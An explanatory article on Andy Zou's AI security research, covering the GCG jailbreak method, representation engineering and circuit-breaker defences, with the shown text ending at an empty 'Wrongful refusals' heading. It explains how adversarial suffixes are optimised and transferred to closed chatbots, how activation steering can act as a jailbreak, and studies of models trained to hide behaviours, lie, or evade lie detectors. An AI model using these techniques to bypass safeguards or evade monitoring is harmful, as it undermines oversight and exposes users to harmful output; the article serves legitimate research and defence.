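# Andy Zou on universal jailbreaks, representation engineering and circuit breakers

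## Andy Zou's path to AI security and the GCG jailbreak

Andy Zou is a computer scientist who studies how people can make AI systems misbehave and how to build systems that resist such attempts. He is a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and a co-founder of Gray Swan AI, a security company. He is best known as first author of three papers, on an automated way to get chatbots to answer requests they normally refuse (2023), methods for reading and changing a model's internal states (2023), and a defence based on those methods called circuit breakers (2024).

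According to his personal page, Zou earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of California, Berkeley, advised by Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, then began a PhD at Carnegie Mellon under Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. Some websites list him as a Berkeley PhD student or as a founder of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation. His page supports neither claim, though he listed the Center as a second affiliation on the 2023 jailbreak paper, which may explain the confusion. Kolter and Fredrikson co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan with him. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, names Fredrikson as chief executive, and Zou's 2025 author note at AI Frontiers, an online publication, lists Zou as chief technology officer.

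Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, is a co-author of all seven of the earlier papers on Zou's page. Two of them measure ability. MMLU tests knowledge across 57 subjects, and Autocast gives a model questions from forecasting tournaments along with only the news available at the time. Two others deal with the reliability of vision models. PixMix blends fractals and similar pictures into training images, and a companion paper tests whether a classifier can detect inputs unlike anything in its training. The remaining three deal with values and conduct. Jiminy Cricket scores the morality of agents' choices in 25 text adventure games, Video Cognitive Empathy tests predictions of how a video makes viewers feel, and MACHIAVELLI uses 134 choose-your-own-adventure games to test whether agents that pursue reward turn to deception and power-seeking. None of the seven was attack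 research, although resilience to adversaries was one of PixMix's goals.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and adversarial examples

In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk about the jailbreak work, Kolter (2023) explained how a chatbot learns to refuse. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of internet text, including dangerous material. They then fine-tune it on chosen examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. From a modest number of these, the model learns to decline harmful requests in general. Kolter granted that this refusal training works well in ordinary use, but objected that it removes no knowledge. He said the developers have "plastered over" what the model learned, and that the right input can still bring it out.

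An input that does so is a jailbreak. Until 2023 people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, for instance by framing a request as role-play. That took effort, and companies could often patch each trick once it became public.

Image recognition had a more systematic version of the problem. Researchers had known for about a decade that an algorithm could find tiny changes to an image's pixels, invisible to a person, that made a classifier mistake a pig for some unrelated object. They call such inputs adversarial examples. Language models use the same kind of neural network, so the same weakness seemed likely, but automated attacks on safety-trained chatbots kept failing. Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and others reported one such failure in 2023. Then Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) got an automated attack to work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and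 Carlini and Nasr became co-authors of the paper's later version.

The team had not planned to attack commercial products. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had broken Meta's openly available chatbot and were discussing the result when Zifan Wang decided to try the same attack on ChatGPT. They were surprised that it worked.

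### How the attack finds its suffix

The method, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), chooses a string of tokens, the adversarial suffix, to add after the user's harmful request. The request itself is unchanged.

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make the model begin its reply by agreeing and restating the user's request. They targeted only this opening because they had noticed, as had earlier jailbreakers, that a model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to comply. A request also has many possible answers, and a suffix tuned to produce one particular harmful text would be useless for other requests.

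Write *q* for the request, *s* for the suffix and *y* for the agreeing phrase, which is *H* tokens long. The search then tries to minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y \mid q, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid q, s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model opens its reply with *y*. If that probability is 1 in 100, the loss is about 4.6; if it is 9 in 10, the loss is about 0.1. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the loss exactly without generating a reply.

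Minimising the loss is hard with text because an attacker can't change a token slightly and see whether the loss rises or falls, as they could by brightening a pixel in an image by a thousandth. Llama-family models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so even a ten-token suffix has about 10^45 possible forms. Earlier researchers had tried optimising the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model, then converting the result back into text. Kolter objected that the best vector almost never corresponds to a real token.

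GCG uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist changes to the suffix. The gradient estimates how much it would help to swap each token in the vocabulary into each position. The estimate is poor because it describes an infinitesimal step, while a swap replaces a whole token. GCG therefore samples from the promising single-token swaps, runs the model on each to get the true loss, keeps the best one and repeats. An older method, AutoPrompt, works in nearly the same way but chooses in advance which position to change. Considering all positions together worked much better for the same amount of computing. Kolter called the procedure about the simplest thing one could do with gradients.

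So far, this method produces a suffix for one request on one model. To get a universal suffix, the team added up the losses over many requests and several models and searched for a single string that lowered the total. Such a string is less likely to rely on an oddity of one request or one model. The search is a white-box attack, meaning it needs the model's weights. ChatGPT's weights are secret, so the team pasted in strings they had found on open models. Researchers say an attack transfers when it is found on one model and also works on another.

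### What the experiments found

The team built a benchmark, AdvBench, with 500 harmful statements and 500 harmful instructions, called "behaviours". An attack on a behaviour succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, and judging this sometimes required a human. The attack success rate is the share of behaviours on which the attack succeeded.

In the white-box test, Zou and colleagues fitted one suffix to 25 behaviours and tested it on others that the search had not used. It worked on 98% of these for Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and on 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained model. The Llama-2 result is more informative because AutoPrompt managed only 35% on that model, but matched the new method's 98% on Vicuna. Vicuna was also an easy target. Later tests by other researchers found that, with no attack at all, it gave harmful answers to 8% of a sample of AdvBench requests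 and to 35% of those in another collection.

For transfer the team used 388 behaviours and suffixes fitted to Vicuna and a similar open model, Guanaco. These are success rates in per cent from the paper's table of results on commercial systems:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With one suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
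| With several suffixes tried in turn (ensemble) | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row, the one people quote, is generous because it counts a success if any of the suffixes works. That is a fair model of a patient attacker, but it doesn't measure how universal any one suffix is. A single suffix worked on GPT-3.5 a bit less than half the time, and Kolter warned his audience of roughly those odds before a live demonstration. The PaLM-2 scores also benefit from a looser test, since the team sampled several replies from that model and counted a success if any complied. The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent too. Its running text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while its introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. None of this changes the main finding, that strings computed on small, freely available models could jailbreak much larger closed ones. The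 figures describe 2023 systems and are no longer current.

### How much follows from it

Zou and colleagues argued that ten years of work on adversarial examples in computer vision had produced defences that almost nobody uses, because they take a lot of computing, make the classifier less accurate and stop only a narrow class of attacks. If the same happens with language models, they wrote, training a model on everything and repairing it afterwards may never be enough, and the field should look for "wholesale alternatives". On their project page they went further, writing that the nature of deep learning might make such threats inevitable. But the paper leaves open whether adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it on the correct responses, could fix the problem, and whether more of the usual safety training would partly fix it.

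Critics had three main replies, two of which the paper had already addressed. One was that Vicuna's makers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which makes it something like a small copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on a copy are known to carry over to the original. The success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 2.1% on Claude-2 fit this explanation well. The paper includes this explanation and proposes training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the success rates rise. But copying does not explain the results on PaLM-2 or Claude-1, which have no such tie to Vicuna. Kolter's preferred hypothesis, which nobody on the team claimed to know was correct, was that all these models learn from much the same internet text and pick up the same patterns, including some that look like noise to a person.

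Another reply is that a filter can reject gibberish that no person would write, and several groups proposed such defences within months. The paper again cites computer vision, where attackers beat every such detector by attacking it and the classifier together. More recently, when Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, Kolter's group ran GCG on it the same day and got it to label harmful requests as safe. That was a white-box attack on a published filter, though, and Kolter conceded that filters make an attacker's work much harder when the attacker cannot see them. Zou and his co-authors also suspected that a filter in Claude's chat window accounted for part of Claude's low score. For a company running a closed service, this reply is stronger than the paper acknowledges.

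The most damaging reply was an experiment by Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), reported in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (since retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*). They rebuilt the three sets of source models from the original work, fitted three suffixes to each set, and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers above the rate without it. Transfer was inconsistent. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average rise was zero. Suffixes fitted to the smaller Llama-2 did not work even on the larger one.

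The robust models differed from the weak ones in their training. Gemma, Llama-2 and Starling had all gone through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had only imitated examples of good behaviour often refused plain requests just as reliably, but the search found a suffix that overcame their refusals within a few steps. The study therefore supports the 2023 paper's claim that a model's refusals are poor evidence of its robustness, but it also undercuts the paper in part, since thorough ordinary safety training did seem to help.

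Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, found little to GPT-4, and wrote that their results did not contradict the earlier ones. They claimed only that GCG does not reliably find universal suffixes for the sturdier models, not that none exist. Their searches had a 24-hour limit, and an attacker with more resources could run longer ones. The two teams' results still conflict on Llama-2. Zou's team reported 84% success with a suffix fitted directly to the smaller Llama-2 model, while Meade's team mostly failed even with direct fitting. Part of the gap may come from the grading and the choice of requests. Meade's team used a safety classifier, whereas Zou's team, by Meade's account, had matched strings. Meade's team also used a more varied set of requests, since 25 of AdvBench's originals mention a bomb. Luck in the search probably matters too. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists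 published GCG success rates on the same Llama-2 model ranging from 23.7% to 88%, and found the attack barely better than no attack on two newer models.

### Disclosure and reception

The team sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before releasing the paper, the code and some working suffixes. Zou and colleagues defended the release on the grounds that the techniques were simple, had appeared before in similar forms, and could be developed by any determined group. They also argued that it added little harm for the time being, because handmade jailbreaks were already all over the internet. They expected the danger to grow once language models began to act on their own, and wanted people to know of the weakness before then. Metz (2023), in the *New York Times* report that broke the story, wrote that the researchers held back some suffixes to prevent widespread misuse.

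By Metz's account, the companies were warned earlier in the same week, which gave them time to do little more than block particular strings. Kolter later said he thought they had done no more than add a pattern match for the exact string in the press coverage. He did not blame them, because a chatbot that explains how to hotwire a car does little harm that a search engine doesn't. He and Fredrikson worried instead about systems that read untrusted text and then take actions.

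The companies told Metz they would keep working on their safeguards. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink its guardrails. Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who had helped test the technology behind ChatGPT, thought it showed how brittle those defences were. Researchers cited the paper more than 400 times in under a year, according to a retrospective that Zou and colleagues wrote for Gray Swan.

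### Where the attack stands now

Suffixes of this kind have become much less effective against leading models. A year after his paper with Meade, Reddy said in *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents* (2025) that universal suffixes had become very hard to find. He could not tell whether this was due to preference training or to the heavy red teaming (attacks that a developer invites to find weaknesses) that companies now do alongside it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports that the latest models are better defended against GCG suffixes, but that attacks spread over several turns of conversation still succeed.

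GCG is now used mainly to measure model safety. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark for language-model safety and adapts its loss function to test newer defences. It is a minor tool among people who break deployed systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. Of these, 19 hide the request in a cipher, and adversarial suffixes are one of the techniques used in the other nine. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that many of the jailbreak patterns ordinary users write, including role-play, need no access to a model's gradients.

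In 2023 Kolter was confident that computer vision had made very little progress on the problem in ten years. Interviewed alongside Fredrikson for Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* in 2026, he said that language models were getting better at resisting jailbreaks because developers explicitly train them to, and that making a model bigger does not make it more resistant. He still called the problem unsolved. Automated attacks have also moved from searching over tokens to using language models trained to break other models. Kolter said that Gray Swan's attack model now outperforms human red-teamers, though Fredrikson immediately added that this holds for a fixed amount of time and a specific set of tasks.

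## Representation engineering: reading and changing what a model represents

Later in 2023, Zou was first author of a second paper, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Zou and his colleagues argued that directions in this space of numbers correspond to concepts such as honesty. If so, people could monitor a model by measuring its activations along a direction, and change what it does by shifting them along that direction.

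### Top-down and bottom-up interpretability

The paper has 21 authors. Zou made his own case for the approach in a talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* (2024). He started from Nicholas Carlini's remark that attacks on systems nobody uses don't matter much, and applied it to interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Much of that field works from the bottom up, tracing individual neurons and circuits (small groups of connected parts that do one job). Zou found this work interesting but said it has little effect on how anyone monitors or controls current systems.

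His alternative is to study the activity of large populations of neurons at once. He compared this to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual particles. Another objection to circuits in the paper is that networks often keep working after researchers remove whole layers, which is hard to explain if each circuit does a fixed job.

The gas law also supports the case for bottom-up work. Physicists can derive the law from the motion of particles, and the derivation shows when it will fail, for instance in a dense gas whose particles attract one another. Nobody has such a derivation for an "honesty direction", so nobody can say in advance where it will stop tracking honesty. Bottom-up work could in principle supply one, and researchers have already traced a few circuits in small models. It can also find features that nobody thought to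 look for, which a top-down search cannot. For example, a sparse autoencoder, a widely used bottom-up tool, is a second network that splits activations into many separate features without anyone naming the concepts first.

Zou said in the talk that combining the two approaches could be interesting, and the paper's appendix calls for research on both. His complaint is about what has proved useful so far.

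### How the method works

The reading method is called linear artificial tomography (LAT), after brain scans. To isolate honesty, the team took true statements and placed each one after two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person. They recorded the model's activations at each token of the statement. Because the statement is identical in both versions, subtracting one set of activations from the other removes most of the statement's content and leaves the effect of the instruction.

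Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a layer has two numbers per token instead of thousands:

| Statement | Honest version | Dishonest version | Difference | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B | (4, 6) | (1, 2) | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The next step is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. It begins by subtracting the average of the points. Here the average is (0.7, 0.7), so subtracting it would remove what the two differences have in common. The method therefore reverses every second difference first. B becomes (−0.6, −0.8), the average becomes (0.1, −0.1), and subtracting it leaves (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, −0.7). These lie on one line, so the main direction, or reading vector, is *v* = (0.71, 0.71).

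The score of a new token with activations *h* is its projection onto that direction, *h · v*. A token at (4, 2) scores about 4.2 and one at (1, 1) about 1.4, so the second looks less honest. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of *v* to its activations as it runs. Adding 2*v* to (1, 1) gives about (2.4, 2.4) and raises the score to about 3.4.

These techniques need almost no labelled data, though Zou said in his talk that they need none. Principal component analysis doesn't identify which end of the line is honest, so the team used a few labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer. For honesty, the two instructions also serve much the same purpose as labels.

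Steering of this kind was not new. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes activation addition, which takes the difference in activations between two prompts, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it at one layer. Zou and his co-authors drew their reading vectors from many pairs and added two stronger methods. One, the contrast vector, runs each new input under both instructions and uses the difference for that particular input, at more than three times the computing cost. The other, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), avoids this cost by fine-tuning a small set of added weights until the model's activations match a target:

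$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l} \left\| h'_l(x) - \left( h_l(x) + \alpha\,[\,h_l(x^+) - h_l(x^-)\,] + \beta v_l \right) \right\|$$

*h* is the original model's activations at layer *l*, and *h′* is the tuned model's. The inputs *x⁺* and *x⁻* are the same text *x* with an instruction to answer truthfully and untruthfully, respectively. For honesty, the team set α to 5 and β to 0, so the reading vector dropped out and the target came entirely from the contrast between the two instructions.

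### The honesty experiments

Zou and colleagues distinguished a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes. A model that states a false belief is honest but not truthful. To separate the two, they used TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared three ways of getting an answer from Meta's Llama-2 chat models. The standard way picks the answer the model gives the highest probability. The second prompts the model to rate how truthful each answer is. The third scores each answer with a truthfulness direction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, for the third method, the range across three small sets of examples used to find the direction.

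| Model size | Most probable answer | Model's own rating | Read from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

The table doesn't quite show that the models knowingly give answers that depart from their internal concept of truth, as the team concluded, or that "a lot of the times, the model is actually lying", as Zou said in his talk. The first column measures which text is most probable, and a popular misconception can be probable without the model asserting it in any strong sense. The team doubled the 70-billion model's accuracy by asking it to rate the answers, without reading its activations. For the 13-billion model, asking for ratings was about as accurate as reading activations. The small model provides the best evidence for hidden knowledge, since its ratings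 were poor and its activations were much more accurate.

Steering raised the 13-billion-parameter model's standard score from 35.9% to 38.8% with a version of activation addition, 42.4% with the reading vector, 47.5% with LoRRA and 54.0% with the contrast vector. The contrast vector's score was the best reported at the time and close to GPT-4's. Steering with a fixed direction, the method most people associate with the paper, produced the smaller gains.

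For each token, the lie detector adds up the dishonesty scores from the middle 20 layers. Using the honesty direction, the team could tell with over 90% accuracy whether they had instructed the model to be honest or dishonest on new examples. For lies the model wasn't instructed to tell, the evidence is mostly demonstrations. In one, a student who got a D− has secretly thrown out the teacher's gradebook and must tell the teacher the grade. The model answered D−, but the detector showed some dishonesty at that token, and the model had given a C almost the same probability as a D (37.3% against 39.8%). When the team added pressure to get a good grade, the model claimed a B+ and the detector responded strongly. The detector also responded when the model merely discussed lying. The team acknowledged this and left a full evaluation to later work.

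### Power-seeking, emotion and memorisation

The paper applies the same tools to about a dozen concepts. On MACHIAVELLI, the benchmark of text games, LoRRA modestly lowered the smaller Llama-2 model's power-seeking score, from 106.2 to 100.0, and its immorality score, from 100.2 to 93.5, with almost no loss of game reward. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Road To Honest AI*, asked whether turning up a power-seeking direction makes a model seek power or only mention power in its answers. The game scores are some evidence that it makes the model seek power, since they are based on actions, but the model takes every action in these games by choosing text.

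Adding a happiness direction to the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%, while adding sadness left it at 0%. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can therefore use steering as a jailbreak. Subtracting a memorisation direction cut the share of famous quotations that a model completed word for word from 89.3% to as little as 37.9%. Its accuracy on historical dates fell only slightly, from 97.2% to 96.2%.

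### Steering against prompting

An audience member asked Zou how his methods compare with telling a model to be honest. He answered that prompting often has a relatively small effect. The paper reports that asking for truthful answers did not raise the standard TruthfulQA score, though its comparison of steering methods does not include a prompted model.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, reached the opposite conclusion on a much broader test. They tried to make two of Google's Gemma-2 models work each of 500 concepts into their answers. They rated the answers from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, combined so that failure on any one pulls down the total. Prompting averaged 0.894, the best fine-tuning method 0.741 and LAT 0.127. LAT was also weak at detecting concepts, scoring 0.712 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Taking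 the difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples scored 0.942, and even counting words scored 0.914.

This result is serious evidence against LAT as a general tool, but it doesn't settle the question about honesty. Wu and colleagues paired examples at random, whereas Zou's team found that closely matched pairs can work better. Many of the concepts Wu's team tested were narrow topics that are easy to ask for in a prompt. They also tested only the fixed direction and left out the contrast vector and LoRRA, the two methods that did best in Zou's paper. On the evidence so far, prompting is the better way to get a model to write about something, and Zou's claim holds for one honesty benchmark on 2023 models.

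Bottom-up tools steered only slightly better than LAT in the same test, with sparse autoencoders averaging 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that the benchmark had underestimated sparse autoencoders. Using a supervised procedure to choose and label features, they got sparse autoencoders to steer almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

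### Does a direction show what a model believes?

A direction can predict a concept without affecting how the model uses it. In Zou's paper, for example, logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier, found the direction that most accurately predicted which of two scenarios was happier, but adding that direction to the activations hardly changed what the model wrote. The team therefore wanted evidence from interventions as well as from prediction, and the steering results provide some for the concept of honesty.

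A few months before Zou's paper, Levinstein and Herrmann had raised a harder problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), where they tested earlier probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. One kind, after Azaria and Mitchell, learned from statements labelled true or false and reached 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into the sentences, accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and a different set of negated sentences to the training data raised it only to 53% to 60%. Another kind needs no labels and looks for a direction that gives a sentence and its negation opposite answers. It did little better than chance, usually because it had learned to detect the negation.

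The philosophical objection is that truth nearly always coincides with some other property. A probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" or "true and in the style of Wikipedia" would pass the same tests as one that tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann thought most of this objection also applied to methods based on principal component analysis. Zou's honesty pairs avoid the problem with negation because both halves contain the same sentence. But the instructions differ, so the resulting direction may track something like "playing a dishonest character".

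Models may still have beliefs to find. Levinstein and Herrmann rejected arguments that models can't have beliefs and called the question largely empirical. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that a single degree of belief, inferred from a highly capable model's outputs, helps predict how the model answers new prompts. This doesn't show that any particular internal direction represents belief.

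Zou's main evidence that the internal measure is a stable belief was that it "doesn't change that much" when a prompt is misleading. The paper's figures support this only when the measure is read from a particular token. When the user suggested a random truthfulness rating, the small Llama-2 model's TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 53.9% to 37.9% when read from the last token of the prompt, the default method. The accuracy of the model's stated ratings fell proportionally less, from 32.2% to 27.3%. When the internal measure was read from the middle of the word "truthfulness" in the prompt, accuracy fell only from 52.4% to 51.8%.

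### Whether lie detectors generalise

Zou told his audience that directions found from about 128 examples in a narrow format generalise "pretty well" to other styles and settings. Later researchers have put related probes through much harder tests and found mixed results.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, then checked whether eight earlier probes flagged the false claims. Many failed, especially when true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, so that the prompt gave nothing away. The team then built three tests that set truth against something it usually accompanies. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that really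 tracks obedience will choose the wrong one. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three after training on simple facts that included answers in conflict with instructions, which suggests that much of the fault lay in the training data. One could object that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying. The team counted it as lying because the user receives the same falsehood either way.

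In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied a more worrying case, models that have learned to conceal something. They trained 13 models with hidden behaviours. One assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender. The belief appears openly in the model's written reasoning, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the denial was a lie. Detectors had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, where 0.5 is chance. On the trained lies, two earlier methods fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and the institute's new probe fell to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

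Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in a well-known 2025 deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Correcting it lowered the probe's reported detection rate from at least 96%, with 1% false alarms, to 73.2%. Cooney and colleagues concluded that detectors may still be useful as one auditing tool among several, but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

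Even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead without saying anything false. One of Zou's demonstrations came close to this. When asked what it would tell the police after killing someone, the model first denied the killing. With its honesty turned up, it said it was a lawyer and would say nothing. Zou remarked that this was technically not lying.

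A developer might also train a model until the lie detector stops responding, which could teach the model to evade the detector instead of being honest. When someone asked Zou whether his measure could still work under such training, he said that a measurement stops being good once it becomes the target, and that benchmarks should be kept separate from methods. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors, and called doing so an important next step.

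## Circuit breakers: stopping harmful output from inside the model

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) moved from steering a model as it runs to retraining it. They proposed a defence against jailbreaks that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful output, as a circuit breaker cuts the current when there is a fault.

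### The position and its rivals

Developers already had two main ways to strengthen a model that refuses harmful requests, adversarial training and filters on its input or output. Zou and colleagues objected that adversarial training makes the model less capable and often fails against attacks it did not include, while filters are cumbersome and can also be fooled. With either approach, the model can still write the harmful answer if someone gets past the defence.

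Circuit breakers are meant to remove a model's ability to produce harmful output. The argument depends on the premise that the representation a model uses to produce a harmful answer is independent of the attack that drew it out. If so, a developer needs examples only of the harmful outputs to prevent, which fall into a manageable number of kinds, and not of the endless variety of inputs that might lead to them. The team also argued that a generative model is easier to defend than an image classifier because it produces an answer over many steps, and an attacker has to keep control through all of them.

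Adversarial training has the longer record, however. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) called it one of the few reliable methods of the past decade, when many alternatives failed under later scrutiny. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not work. They said only training that keeps generating new attacks against the current model has produced real robustness, and then only to the kind of attack it used. The argument for filters is more practical, since a company can add one without changing its model. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters meant to catch instructions planted in the text a model reads, and got past all of them at rates from 71% to over 90%. They still thought filters were worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

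### How representation rerouting works

The team's main technique, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers that the team generated with an uncensored language model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound alarming, which the model should go on handling as before. For Llama-3, Meta's safety-trained model, the team added examples of correct refusals.

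Llama-3 posed a further problem because a harmful request primes it to refuse, so its activations are not the ones the researchers want to disrupt. They avoided this by deleting the request and keeping only the harmful answer, which puts the model in roughly the state it would be in after a successful jailbreak.

Training compares two copies of the model as they read the same text. One stays frozen. The other has a small set of adjustable weights, as in the LoRRA method from the representation engineering paper. Write *h* for the frozen copy's representation at a given layer and *h′* for the adjustable copy's. On harmful text, training minimises the rerouting loss:

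$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if the frozen copy's representation is (3, 4), its length is 5. The adjustable copy starts out identical, so the loss is 1. If training moves it to (4, 3), the loss falls to (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and at (4, −3) it is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Moving on to (−3, −4) would take the similarity to −1, but the cut-off keeps the loss at zero, so the loss does not push the vector past the right angle. Stopping there is sensible because a vector at a right angle has no component left in the original direction, whereas a fully reversed vector still contains the original with its sign flipped.

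On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two representations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|h - h'\|$$

The total loss is a weighted sum whose weights change during training. At step *t* of *T*, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the retain loss has weight α*t*/2*T*. For Llama-3 the team set α to 10, so the weights start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway, and finish at 5 and 5. Training therefore concentrates first on disrupting harmful representations, then gives increasing weight to preserving the others. It took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

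The paper mentions other targets for *h′*, including the fixed random direction used in RMU, an earlier unlearning method whose loss did not converge in the team's tests. The cosine loss does not specify where a harmful representation should end up, and a model often produces gibberish after its circuit breakers have fired.

The method needs training examples that cover a wide range of harms, though it does not need examples of jailbreaks. When the team trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strong for that category and weaker for others, especially when the training category was narrow, such as cybercrime.

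### Results on HarmBench

The main test was HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika, Long Phan, Zou and nine others introduced in *HarmBench* (2024) because researchers had measured attacks in different ways, so their results could not be compared. It includes harmful requests, standard versions of many attacks and a language model that judges whether an answer complies. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), this model's judgments match people's about as well as GPT-4's do. The first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. It also included R2D2, an adversarially trained model that was the most robust to GCG at the time.

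Zou and colleagues tested two small open models with plain requests and nine attacks, and checked the judge's verdicts by hand. The table shows success rates for some of the attacks, in per cent (lower is better). The average covers all ten conditions. MT-Bench tests how well a model follows instructions and is scored out of 10.

| Test | Mistral-7B | R2D2 (Mistral) | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
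|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translated requests | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Input embedding (white-box) | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

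The Llama-3 results are better evidence than the Mistral results. Ordinary Mistral complied with more than half of the harmful requests even without an attack, so much of its improvement came from learning to refuse. Llama-3 already refused most plain requests, and its average compliance rate still fell by 90%. On a wider set of knowledge and reasoning tests, Mistral's score stayed at 65.4 and Llama-3's fell from 68.8 to 68.3.

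R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it had trained on, and against translated requests. It did much worse against most of the other attacks, which is consistent with the criticism that adversarial training doesn't generalise. But R2D2 is only one adversarially trained model, and its low MT-Bench score is not entirely due to adversarial training, because it also skipped the preference training that many chatbots receive. The comparison also didn't include a model adversarially trained on the circuit breaker team's own data. The team's description of the attacks as "unseen" is slightly too strong, because although no attacks went into the training data, the researchers chose their training settings using attacks from HarmBench's validation set.

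### Wrongful refusals

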